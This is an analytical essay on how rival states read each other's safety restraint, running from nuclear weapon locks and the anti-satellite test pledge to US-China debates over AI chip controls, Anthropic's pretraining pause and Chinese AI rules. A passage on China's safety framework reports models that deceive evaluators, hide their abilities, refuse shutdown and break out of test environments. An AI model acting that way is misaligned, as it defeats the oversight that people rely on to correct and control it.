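Later locks were more sophisticated and more closely integrated with the weapon, so it was harder to explain the lock without also explaining the weapon. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Clinton administration had kept the technology from China for fear of teaching it too much about American weapons. That fear outweighed the benefit to China and the safety the United States would have gained from secure Chinese weapons.

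After the attacks of September 2001, the US government worried that terrorists might seize a Pakistani nuclear weapon. According to the same newspaper, some American officials did not want to reveal how the locks worked, while Pakistani officials suspected that American technology might contain a hidden switch for disabling their warheads. The United States instead spent almost $100 million on other help, including helicopters, night-vision equipment and training. If a government offered software for controlling AI systems to a rival, the rival would probably be suspicious too, with some justification, because hidden functions in software can be very hard to find.

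Russia and the United States went further in the 1990s. They agreed in 1994 to exchange technical information on the safety and security of warheads, and their weapons laboratories worked together for years. But the Cold War had ended, and Moscow needed money and equipment to guard its nuclear material. Two countries that each suspect the other of trying to win a race should not be expected to be as open.

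Cooperation with China was more limited and easier to disrupt. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that both countries were keen to work together on civilian nuclear matters after the political opening of the 1970s, when the United States was far ahead in every area. Their weapons laboratories began working together on protecting nuclear material in the mid-1990s, but American allegations of Chinese espionage ended that programme within a few years. In 2016 the two governments opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing. By 2026, according to the American nonprofit NTI, strategic competition had "derailed official engagement" on nuclear security, and non-governmental experts met at the centre that July to continue the discussion.

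RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the Soviet precedent to AI. It argues that Washington may again want, for its own sake, to make a competitor safer, and that contact between experts now could make cooperation possible later. But helping China make its AI safer might also make that AI more capable. RAND therefore suggests that it may be wiser to discuss risk management or incident reporting than to cooperate on technical work.

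That caution is reasonable, because more reliable AI is also a better weapon, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. But discussing only the safest topics may do the least to prevent an accident. From an incident report, a rival can learn that a kind of failure is possible without learning how to fix it. Even that knowledge may help a country with capable engineers a good deal, as the news that locks existed may have helped the Soviet Union.

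### The anti-satellite pledge of 2022

On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly straight from Earth to a satellite instead of approaching it from orbit. Five months earlier Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites with such a missile, and the seven people aboard the International Space Station had taken shelter in their capsules.

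Debris from such a test threatens every country's satellites, including the testing country's own. China's test in January 2007 created more than 3,500 pieces large enough to track, and over 2,500 were still in orbit 18 years later, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*. The United States had a particular interest in preventing more debris because American daily life and overseas military operations depend heavily on satellites (Carnegie Endowment, 2022). The Pentagon strongly supported the pledge.

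The promise was narrow. Carnegie pointed out that the United States could still test an anti-satellite missile against a simulated target. The Secure World Foundation adds that Washington could still develop the weapons and even use them in a war.

Canada made the same pledge in May 2022, and France became the ninth country to follow the United States that autumn, as Breaking Defense's *US call for halting kinetic anti-satellite tests gets boost from UN vote* (2022) reported. In August 2023 the European Union announced that all 27 of its members had made the pledge, which brought the total to 35, including the United States. By January 2025, 37 countries had joined the United States. Most of them were American allies, and none of them had ever destroyed a satellite with a missile.

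Support at the United Nations was much broader. On 7 December 2022 the General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, for a legally non-binding resolution calling on all states to make the commitment. SpacePolicyOnline's *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests* lists China and Russia among the opponents and India among the abstainers. Of the four countries that had carried out such tests, only the United States voted in favour.

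More than a hundred governments therefore voted for the resolution without making the pledge themselves. Hyerin Kim, a South Korean diplomat, said in June 2023 that some of them needed time to review what the pledge would mean at home, SpaceNews reported. A government that doesn't expect to build an anti-satellite missile can also vote for the resolution to show that it dislikes debris, but see no point in renouncing such a missile.

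### The objection that the leader had finished testing

The Chinese military's newspaper, PLA Daily, attacked the proposal within weeks. It argued that the United States had begun testing in 1959, had conducted more tests than any other country and no longer needed to continue. The newspaper said the real aim was to "strengthen themselves and weaken others", Liu reports in *China's military blasts US call to ban anti-satellite missile tests*.

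In August 2023, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Wang Wenbin called the proposal "fake arms control", in the translation used by the South China Morning Post's *China slams US call to ban anti-satellite missile tests*. In the official English version, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on August 23, 2023* (2023), he objected that the pledge covers only tests, not the development, production, deployment or use of the weapons. He also cited American missile defence tests, directed-energy weapons and a system for jamming satellite communications. Russia likewise complained that the proposal did not cover existing weapons, and both governments wanted a binding treaty against placing weapons in orbit.

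The objection about finished testing is serious, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the United States and China each value a cleaner orbit at 3, and another destructive test would be worth 1 to the United States but 5 to China. A mutual halt would leave the United States 2 better off and China 2 worse off, so China should refuse to join even if it is certain that American intentions are good. The American offer also gives China no reason to be certain, because an exploitative United States would gain at least as much from the halt as a restrained one.

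American analysts accept part of this argument. In August 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* argued that Washington would almost certainly not have made the pledge if it had doubted its ability to disrupt rival satellites in wartime. The United States destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile defence interceptor in 2008. Missile and anti-satellite technologies overlap heavily, and a missile that can carry its payload 2,000 kilometres across the Earth can typically lift it about 1,000 kilometres into space. The United States can therefore learn a good deal about attacking satellites from missile defence tests that the pledge permits.

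But the same reasoning weakens the Chinese position. Satellites follow predictable paths and are usually easier to hit than warheads, so China could also rely on missile defence tests and simulations. It had already destroyed a satellite at an altitude of about 865 kilometres in 2007. If another destructive test is worth only 1 to China as well, a mutual halt leaves both countries 2 better off. China would still have had reasons to refuse, but they have more to do with the wider rivalry in space than with a need for more tests. For example, it might have wished to keep its options open or to avoid endorsing an American rule that did not restrict American jammers.

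The Reagan administration raised a similar objection after the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov announced a halt to anti-satellite tests in August 1983. The Soviet Union had already spent years testing a weapon that approached its target in orbit, and the United States was about to start testing a new missile launched from an F-15 fighter, so the administration saw the halt as a way to preserve a Soviet advantage.

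Congress responded differently to the Soviet halt. In December 1985, three months after the F-15 missile destroyed a satellite, it barred further tests against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union held off. According to the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome*, Reagan threatened in 1986 to veto a bill that kept the ban. The Air Force cancelled the missile in 1988. The Soviet halt, which looked self-serving to one part of the American government, was thus useful to legislators who already disliked the programme. But they acted only after the missile had worked, so the Americans also had less to lose by stopping.

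### A norm that does not depend on Beijing

The pledge's supporters can reply that it was never meant only to persuade China. The Secure World Foundation describes how national commitments, UN votes and repeated discussion can gradually establish a norm, so that a country that creates debris faces greater political consequences. The pledge could also reduce debris without foreign cooperation by preventing the next American test.

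There is good evidence that the idea spread beyond American allies. When the UN committee on disarmament approved the resolution in November 2022, a senior State Department official told Breaking Defense that it had strong support from developing countries that were often sceptical of American proposals. By January 2025, 54 companies from 17 countries had also signed a statement supporting the halt.

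It is harder to show that the norm has prevented any tests. The Federation of American Scientists mentions no destructive test after Russia's in November 2021, but such tests were rare even before the pledge. Eleven years passed between the American strike of 2008 and India's test of 2019, so a gap of less than five years is weak evidence that the norm works.

Washington may have made the pledge harder for rivals to accept by criticizing Chinese and Russian tests in its announcement without mentioning the American or Indian ones. The Federation suggests that future proposals should name every country that has tested. This would remove an easy excuse for refusing, though it would not answer China's strategic objections.

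### The pledge in 2026

No American law requires the halt. Two resolutions supporting the UN vote lapsed when the 2021–22 Congress ended, and Lowy's October 2026 article found no later bill that would make the pledge binding. In July 2026 the American delegate to a UN working group said that Washington preferred voluntary rules and listed seven proposals for responsible behaviour in space, which did not include the anti-satellite pledge. The United States had not withdrawn the pledge, but a rival could reasonably wonder how much the new administration valued it.

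Meanwhile the wider competition intensified. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a missile defence system, later named Golden Dome, that would include interceptors in orbit. Raju (2026) reports in *Space security governance* that China and Russia jointly condemned it that May, and that the United States and Israel cast the only votes against that year's UN resolution on preventing an arms race in space. The United States has long argued that the treaty Russia and China propose defines space weapons badly and could not be verified. In 2018 it called their position "hollow and hypocritical", and in 2022 China's foreign ministry accused the United States of hypocrisy over the pledge.

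In September 2026 the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, said that the United States had weapons in orbit. Moscow replied that there was still time to stop an arms race (CNA, *Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race*, 2026). By December Russia had told the UN that it would stop reporting its military satellites. Gohd (*Russia tells the UN it will no longer report its military satellites*, 2026) describes this as a breach of a 50-year-old agreement.

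These events support part of the Chinese objection. The United States kept its promise about one kind of test while putting other weapons into space, so the promise was a poor guide to its wider plans. The events do not show that the promise was insincere, because Washington never said it would stop competing.

Lowy argues that each side offers binding rules only where it would give up little that it values, and proposes writing the pledge into American law as a way to test this with little sacrifice. A military planner might object that nobody can fully trust a weapon without a destructive test, or that a future president may need to respond to a Russian or Chinese surprise. A law would address the complaint that any administration can drop the pledge, but not the complaint that the United States has already finished testing, since banning something a country no longer needs to do also gives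 up little.

### Why one measure was easier to copy

| | Nuclear weapon locks | Anti-satellite test halt |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | A technical speech to arms-control specialists | A vice president's announcement, then a UN vote |
| What the rival had to do | Build its own locks, without telling anyone | Renounce a kind of test in public |
| Shared benefit | Fewer unauthorized launches | Less debris |
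| Effect on relative power | Very little | Small, but China thought it favoured the United States |
| Rivalry in other fields | Intense, soon after the Cuban missile crisis | Intense, especially over missile defence and weapons in orbit |
| Rival's response | Adopted locks later, perhaps for its own reasons | China and Russia voted against the resolution |

Rivalry was intense in both cases, so it cannot by itself explain why they turned out differently. How each measure was offered probably mattered, because the Soviet Union could copy a good idea without admitting where it came from, whereas China would have had to endorse an American proposal in front of the whole UN. The effect on relative power could also explain the difference, since locks took no weapons or tests away from the Soviet Union. Two cases are too few to separate these explanations.

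A public pledge also has advantages over a quiet exchange of ideas, because other governments can join it and anyone with the right sensors can see a country break it by blowing up a satellite. American officials had no comparable way to check whether a Soviet warhead had a lock. A government that wants a rival to make its AI safer may do best to share a useful method and expect no acknowledgement. If it also wants evidence that the rival has adopted the method, it will have to make a request that the rival can refuse.

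## How Beijing has read American AI safety choices

China's military newspaper complained that the United States would give up little under its anti-satellite pledge and keep its advantage. Chinese officials and newspapers have raised a similar objection to American calls for AI safety. Their grievance is more specific here because the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and several American safety measures since then have come with new restrictions or calls for them.

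### The 2023 order and the 2025 Action Plan

President Biden's order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government direct private industry. It required developers to tell the government about very large training runs and the results of their safety tests. Biden also told the Commerce Department to draft a rule requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who were training powerful models. His administration had tightened the chip controls thirteen days before he signed the order.

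Chinese officials objected to American chip controls without rejecting safety rules. The day after the new restrictions, Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposed "unilateral coercive measures" in the AI supply chain and called for testing AI systems according to their risk. Two days after Biden signed the order, China joined the United States and more than two dozen other countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The prominent Chinese academics Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin had just written a paper with Western scientists that urged governments to register and monitor advanced models. These statements show that Chinese officials and scholars could support AI safety while condemning chip controls, although none of them assessed Biden's order.

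Trump revoked the order in January 2025 but left the chip controls in force. A Chinese official who wanted to know which American policies last would have noticed that the controls had survived a change of president and party, while the safety rules had not.

*Winning the Race*, Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, included some safety measures, such as interpretability research and government evaluations of advanced models. It also called for stricter enforcement of chip export controls and for countering Chinese influence in international bodies. Three days later, without naming the United States, Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world organization for AI cooperation.

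That month Washington also let the chip company Nvidia resume selling one of its weaker AI chips, the H20, to China. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had hidden "back doors", citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that it had any. The Action Plan had proposed exploring location checks on advanced chips, which some researchers see as a way to verify AI agreements. The Chinese regulator saw them as a possible means of spying on Chinese users or disabling their equipment. Pakistani officials had similarly suspected that American technology for securing their warheads contained a hidden switch.

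### The White House Accord and the Pentagon dispute

On 24 September 2026, before meeting Xi in Washington, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Five days later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies, so a foreign ministry that had believed the post would have had to revise its view.

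The Accord gained deadlines in December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. If the companies comply, Beijing will have some evidence that Washington can get its leading developers to act together. It will learn much less about American intentions, because an exploitative government would also want its AI companies to have competent auditors.

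A Chinese general would have more reason to study the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The company wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September 2026, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). A California court had found a parallel designation under a different law to be unconstitutional retaliation, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

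The dispute could make Anthropic's other safety promises somewhat easier for a rival to believe, because the company cared enough about a limit on military use to fight its own government over it. But the rival could also conclude from the government's refusal to accept that limit that a company's restraint may not restrain the armed forces at all. Officials in Beijing may have drawn different conclusions.

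### Amodei's call for a slowdown

In his September essay, Amodei proposed slowing AI development in three steps. First, companies would admit outside evaluators. Next, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote that the order was not strict.

He wanted Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stop smuggling, and prevent Chinese companies from using data centres abroad, Stan reported. Anthropic has made a similar case in a paper about the United States and China in 2028, which urged democracies not to "make it easier for the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] to catch up".

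Amodei sees no contradiction between these demands and a slowdown. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, he said that a country two years ahead could perhaps use six months of its lead to make its AI safe. If the two countries were level, the United States would have to worry both that Chinese systems were unsafe and that China would use them to dominate it. Chip controls preserve the lead without requiring American developers to go faster, so in his view they give those developers time to be careful.

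The same arithmetic looks worse from Beijing. If the United States used six months of a two-year lead for safety work, it would still be eighteen months ahead. If chip controls slowed China by six months over the same period, the lead would return to two years. An exploitative American government would be content with that, so China could infer little about American intentions from a slowdown on those terms. Amodei wrote that pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This may have reassured American readers, but Chinese readers could also see from it that the proposal was meant to preserve the American advantage.

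### What the critics objected to

The foreign ministry's reply of 14 September is clearer in Chinese than in English. In Xinhua's English report, Guo Jiakun condemned "fear-mongering", which could refer to fear of AI. In Zhu and Wang's (2026) Chinese report for state television, *外交部：散播威胁叙事只会干扰AI全球治理进程*, he objected to people "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". He was asked about American AI companies that had described China's AI development as a threat to the United States, so he was answering a claim about China and did not dismiss the dangers of AI.

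The next day a reporter asked Guo about the calls for a slowdown. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he replied that the speed of AI development made it more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He said that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone. He also mentioned that Chinese authorities had just published a new version of their AI safety framework, but he neither endorsed nor attacked a slowdown.

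State newspapers were harsher. An editorial in the *Global Times*, a nationalist tabloid under the Communist Party's main newspaper, said the essay might look like a rational statement about safety but was really a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). A similar commentary, Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), opened by comparing the proposal to "anti-involution", the Chinese government's term for curbing destructive competition between companies, but then called this a disguise. The comparison suggests that even a hostile commentator expected Chinese readers to find a slowdown attractive in itself.

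The Decoder, a Western technology news site, had already used the phrase "Cold War playbook" in a headline about an earlier essay by Amodei, which called for tighter chip controls and a coalition of democracies that would deny technology to their adversaries. The phrase is therefore not good evidence of a specifically Chinese bias.

Chinese researchers gave more specific criticisms. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms industry commentator, told the *Global Times* that Amodei accepted the need for Chinese cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese companies whose models anyone can download. The newspaper put that commercial motive in its headline, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). These scholars are not a fair sample of Chinese opinion, because the newspaper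 chose whom to quote.

Others in China were more open to cooperation. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that week that the two countries increasingly needed to work together on AI, ABC News reported. The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so he may have meant foreign spying or political stability as much as losing control of AI.

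Some of the distrust concerned the companies more than the American government. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, wrote a personal blog post that spread widely in September (Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). He expected AI to match his programming skills within a year and wrote that he kept working on it only because other companies would build it anyway. He did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI openly and cheaply, and he especially did not want Anthropic to control it. A slowdown led by Anthropic would hardly reassure someone with that fear, even if Washington lifted every chip restriction.

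### Companies as arms of the American state

China's commerce ministry took Amodei's essay as evidence of American ambitions, although the essay was one executive's opinion and the president had just rejected his main proposal.

Chinese military analysts had made a similar connection a decade earlier. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. The American researcher Elsa Kania reported in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that the Chinese armed forces responded with high-level seminars on what the match meant for war. Xiao's 2025 study examines Chinese military writing about AlphaGo, the case that Patell and Guest cite. DeepMind, the London laboratory that built AlphaGo, was owned by the American company Google, and DeepMind's founders had reportedly made Google agree to keep their technology out of military use.

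The analysts had some reason to disregard that condition. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, but dropped the promise in February 2025, so a planner who had treated it as permanent would have been wrong. Military analysts may also exaggerate a rival's strength, because an alarming account of American AI helps to justify their own programmes.

AlphaGo is weaker evidence about how Beijing interprets a company's restraint. An army can use a private company's program, so it makes sense for a rival to count a company's capabilities as potential state power. It makes less sense to count a company's caution as state caution, because the state can ignore it or turn to another supplier. This could explain why the commerce ministry attributed Amodei's demand for chip controls to the United States but did not credit the country with his wish to slow down.

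Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, offered the *Global Times* another explanation. He argued that once people describe AI as a technology that will decide national security, an AI company stops being an ordinary business and becomes "strategic infrastructure". Amodei describes AI this way. The Pentagon dispute partly supports Liu's point, because the government punished a company that tried to limit military use, which suggests that it sees AI companies as strategic assets. But Anthropic could refuse and sue the government, which an arm of the state could not do.

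Chinese officials do not always treat American companies and the American government as one. When Guo said that no single country or "enterprise" could solve the problem alone, he treated companies as actors in their own right. A foreign ministry that wants to negotiate with Washington also has reason to keep an executive's opinions separate from official policy.

### What a six-week delay can signal

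On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He said the company wanted better alignment and stronger protection for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. No security incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of a lead that size.

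The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reached a much smaller figure. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days in the group's model, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. That is 0.5% to 1.6% of the same lead. The delay is short because Anthropic's other research continues during the pause.

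Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long such waits would postpone superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

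| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pause in pretraining | Under way at Anthropic | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait | An experiment at Anthropic | AI research becomes fully automated about 2 weeks later, and superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | Proposed as law | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later |
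| 60- to 90-day wait | Proposed as law | AI research becomes fully automated about 2 months later |

If developers keep applying the 14-day wait as AI progress accelerates, the estimates suggest it would set them back more over time than the widely reported pause. But the wait is an installment cost, the kind of signal that Quek's participants found least persuasive, and nobody in Beijing can see whether Anthropic's researchers leave a new model unused for two weeks.

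An exploitative developer would also give up two or three days of progress to look responsible, so the pause doesn't show whether a developer is exploitative or restrained. It does show that Anthropic's managers can hold back a major training run when they want to. The pause may also have hurt Anthropic more commercially than technically. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company had listed its shares on 19 November after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Telling new shareholders about a delay within two weeks of the listing put its share price at some risk. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment and security, which could slow it down more than the pause if they stay there.

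Part of the delay might even look hostile from Beijing. The United States has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" attempts to extract the capabilities of American AI systems, and better protection for model weights keeps them from Chinese intelligence as well as from criminals and terrorists. Six weeks that an American reader considers safety work may look to a Chinese official like an effort to lock China out.

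Lifland wants a far larger sacrifice. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible. The pause would be a more informative signal because an American government that planned to exploit its lead would lose a great deal by pausing. A restrained government would also lose a good deal if China used the pause to catch up.

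### Chinese coverage of the delay

No official Chinese verdict on the delay seems to have appeared in its first days, but several Chinese news organizations reported it without hostility. *Anthropic和Open AI同日发声关注AI安全 Anthropic暂停新模型训练至少六周* (2026), in the business magazine Caixin, gave a series of recent cyberattacks involving AI as background to the delay and noted that Anthropic would wait longer if its security was not ready by January. Caixin linked the report to a September commentary whose headline argued that holding the line on AI safety would be better than calling for a slowdown.

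Fan (2026), in *Anthropic将下一代AI模型预训练推迟至明年1月*, presented Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model in the context of the Democrats' victory in the congressional elections, which made it look like a response to American politics. A longer ifeng report, *Anthropic推迟下一代AI模型训练至明年1月 呼吁立法限制AI自我进化* (2026), said in its headline that Anthropic had put the brakes on AI. It also quoted an American critic who thought the waiting periods were too short, and mentioned doubts about whether Anthropic's conduct matched its words.

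None of the three reports mentioned chip controls, although Amodei had repeated in the new essay that the United States should seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Chinese readers learned about the delay but not the demand that had caused such anger in September. The calmer coverage would make sense if that demand was the main irritant, but these commercial news outlets may simply be less combative than the *Global Times*.

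### Chip controls or general distrust

Chinese critics responded with hostility to Amodei's first essay, perhaps because they found its call for safety unconvincing when paired with a demand for chip controls. Or they may distrust Washington so much that they would have dismissed any American restraint.

The foreign ministry's behaviour fits the explanation based on chip controls. Guo criticized threat narratives about China one day and called for stronger safeguards the next. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks after new chip restrictions, so its diplomats could accept a shared statement about danger while they were angry about the controls. Countries friendly to China have made the same complaint. Roytburg reports that Pakistan, a founding member of a new Chinese-led AI organization, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments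 of denial of technology".

The evidence for general distrust comes from cases in which the United States asked China to give up nothing comparable or offered it something. The anti-satellite pledge did not restrict sales to China, but Beijing still called it fake arms control. When Washington allowed sales of the H20, Chinese regulators looked for a trap. In December 2025 Trump went further and agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to China, but he also demanded 25% of the revenue, so Beijing could easily attribute the concession to money.

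Chip controls probably explain more of the foreign ministry's position, while general distrust explains more of the positions taken by the *Global Times* and the regulators. Years of controls would also make a reasonable official more distrustful of whatever Washington did next, so lifting them might not restore trust quickly.

| Possible event | If chip controls are the main problem | If Beijing distrusts any American restraint |
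|---|---|---|
| Washington limits its own developers and eases chip controls | Officials welcome the limit | Officials look for a hidden purpose in both steps |
| An American company slows down without mentioning China | Chinese comment is neutral or favourable | Critics still call it containment |
| Internal Chinese assessments become public | Analysts judge the slowdown separately from the controls | Analysts treat the slowdown as a deception |

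Easing the controls would be an informative signal because an exploitative American government would hate to do it. It would also be risky, since limited access to chips is one of the main constraints on Chinese AI. An administration that agreed with Amodei would believe it was giving up the lead that makes caution possible. One that eased the controls for other reasons, such as revenue, would take the same risk but get little credit for restraint.

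### Public statements and private assessments

Chinese officials had a reason to denounce the chip controls loudly in September. Xi was due to meet Trump ten days after Guo's first remarks, and looser controls were among his main requests. Calling the controls unjust could help Xi argue for loosening them, whatever Chinese analysts thought of Amodei's sincerity. Xi then told reporters at the White House that both countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI "under human control", which suited his interest in looking responsible.

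State newspapers also have a domestic audience, and an editor risks little by being too harsh about an American company. An official who privately admired the slowdown might not want to praise a man who had just called China's rise in AI a grave danger.

Better evidence would come from documents that officials write for each other, or from decisions that require them to give something up. If Chinese regulators delayed a major domestic model soon after an American pause, that might mean they took the American signal seriously, but they could also be responding to a danger in the model itself. Soviet planning papers eventually suggested that Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing was more than propaganda, but similar Chinese papers on AI may stay closed for decades.

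## How Washington has read Chinese AI regulation

American officials face the same problem when they interpret Chinese AI rules. China has regulated generative AI since August 2023, and it controls public chatbots more tightly than any American federal law does. But its binding rules mostly concern what chatbots may tell the public, and its clearest warnings about AI escaping human control appear in guidance that companies aren't legally required to follow.

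### What the rules require

| Measure | What it asks for | Legal force | Severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, August 2023 | Security assessment and registration of public services that could influence opinion | Binding | Hardly any |
| Generative AI security standard, February 2024 | Tests that companies use in the assessment | Binding in practice for registration | A general warning |
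| Labelling measures, September 2025 | Visible labels and hidden markers on AI-generated content | Binding | None |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, yearly since September 2024 | Precautions against a long list of risks | Guidance | Many |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Ways to detect, interrupt and recover from an agent's improper behaviour | Guidelines from several agencies | Some |

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must assess it and file the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. Officials also test the model with their own questions before registering it. The CAC reported 302 registered services by the end of 2024. The 2023 measures exempt developers that don't offer services to the public in China, so a company can use a powerful model internally, or build one for the armed forces, without registering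 it.

The security standard comes from TC260, a national committee that writes cybersecurity standards. It tells companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from inciting subversion to discrimination and copyright infringement. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes the standard's ban on content that "violates core Socialist values". A service must also suspend a user who enters three illegal or "unhealthy" prompts in a row, or five in a day. The standard tells companies to be careful with models that can deceive humans or copy or modify themselves, but none of the 31 risks covers those abilities.

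TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) goes much further. It describes models that acquire system privileges without permission, deceive evaluators and hide their real abilities. It also mentions reports of models that refused to shut down and others that broke out of a test environment into real systems. It states that AI has begun to accelerate its own improvement, and calls for research into shared rules for catastrophic risks. But it makes promoting innovation the first priority.

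The framework is voluntary for companies. In an interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar in Beijing, called it a yardstick that regulators can use to judge a company. A company that ignored it might therefore have trouble with officials later, even if it had broken no law.

The binding measures of 2026 add little on severe risk. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January, calls in general terms for better monitoring of AI risks. In September the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles on civil liability for deepfakes, voice cloning and AI errors, according to *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules* (Mills, 2026). China still had no single national AI law in November, when an official of its planning agency promised to speed up work on one, Caixin reported.

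Chinese companies have also made safety promises. Zhipu, a Beijing developer also known as Z.ai, signed the corporate safety pledges at the 2024 Seoul summit, although China did not join the governments' statement there. Signatories promised to set thresholds for severe risks and not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, promised to form safety teams and check their models for dangerous behaviour before release.

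### Three American explanations

Some American researchers think Beijing takes severe AI risk seriously. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who works from Chinese-language sources, argued in 2024 that Chinese elites' views on AI safety were changing quickly. A stronger version of this case rests on later statements by Chinese leaders. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, traces official discussion of that risk from China's first framework in September 2024 to a July 2026 speech in which Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control".

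Others think the rules mainly serve political control. David Cowhig, a former American diplomat who translates Chinese policy documents, dismisses talk of an AI doomsday as a distraction. In *2026: Preventing AI Doomsday? PRC AI Policy* (Cowhig, 2026), he writes that Chinese leaders have been considering how AI might help build a country guided by Xi Jinping Thought, and points to efforts to keep training data "ideologically pure". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a House committee in June 2025 that AI built in authoritarian countries would be bound up with authoritarianism. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, warned American businesses that the developers of the models they use increasingly "answer to Beijing".

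A more cynical explanation is that China talks about safety to win relief from chip controls or to slow American companies down. Americans have hinted at this more often than they have argued for it. Roytburg came close to arguing it, observing that Xi's remarks at the White House in September let Beijing present itself as the responsible party on AI while Xi was seeking looser chip controls.

These explanations are compatible. Engineers on a standards committee may fear losing control of AI while censors worry about political jokes and diplomats look for a bargaining tool. Washington would do better to ask how much of Chinese policy each one explains.

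### Is safety language a bargaining tactic?

The framework gives the cynical explanation some support. It lists export controls as a safety risk, saying that certain countries use them to disrupt the global AI supply chain "maliciously". An American trade policy therefore appears in the same list as rogue AI agents, which could let a diplomat present a demand for chips as a safety proposal.

But the timing does not fit a tactic designed for the September summit. TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework ten days before Xi met Trump, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported. TC260 had released the two earlier versions during the same event in 2024 and 2025, and the first already contained both the warning about loss of control and the complaint about export controls.

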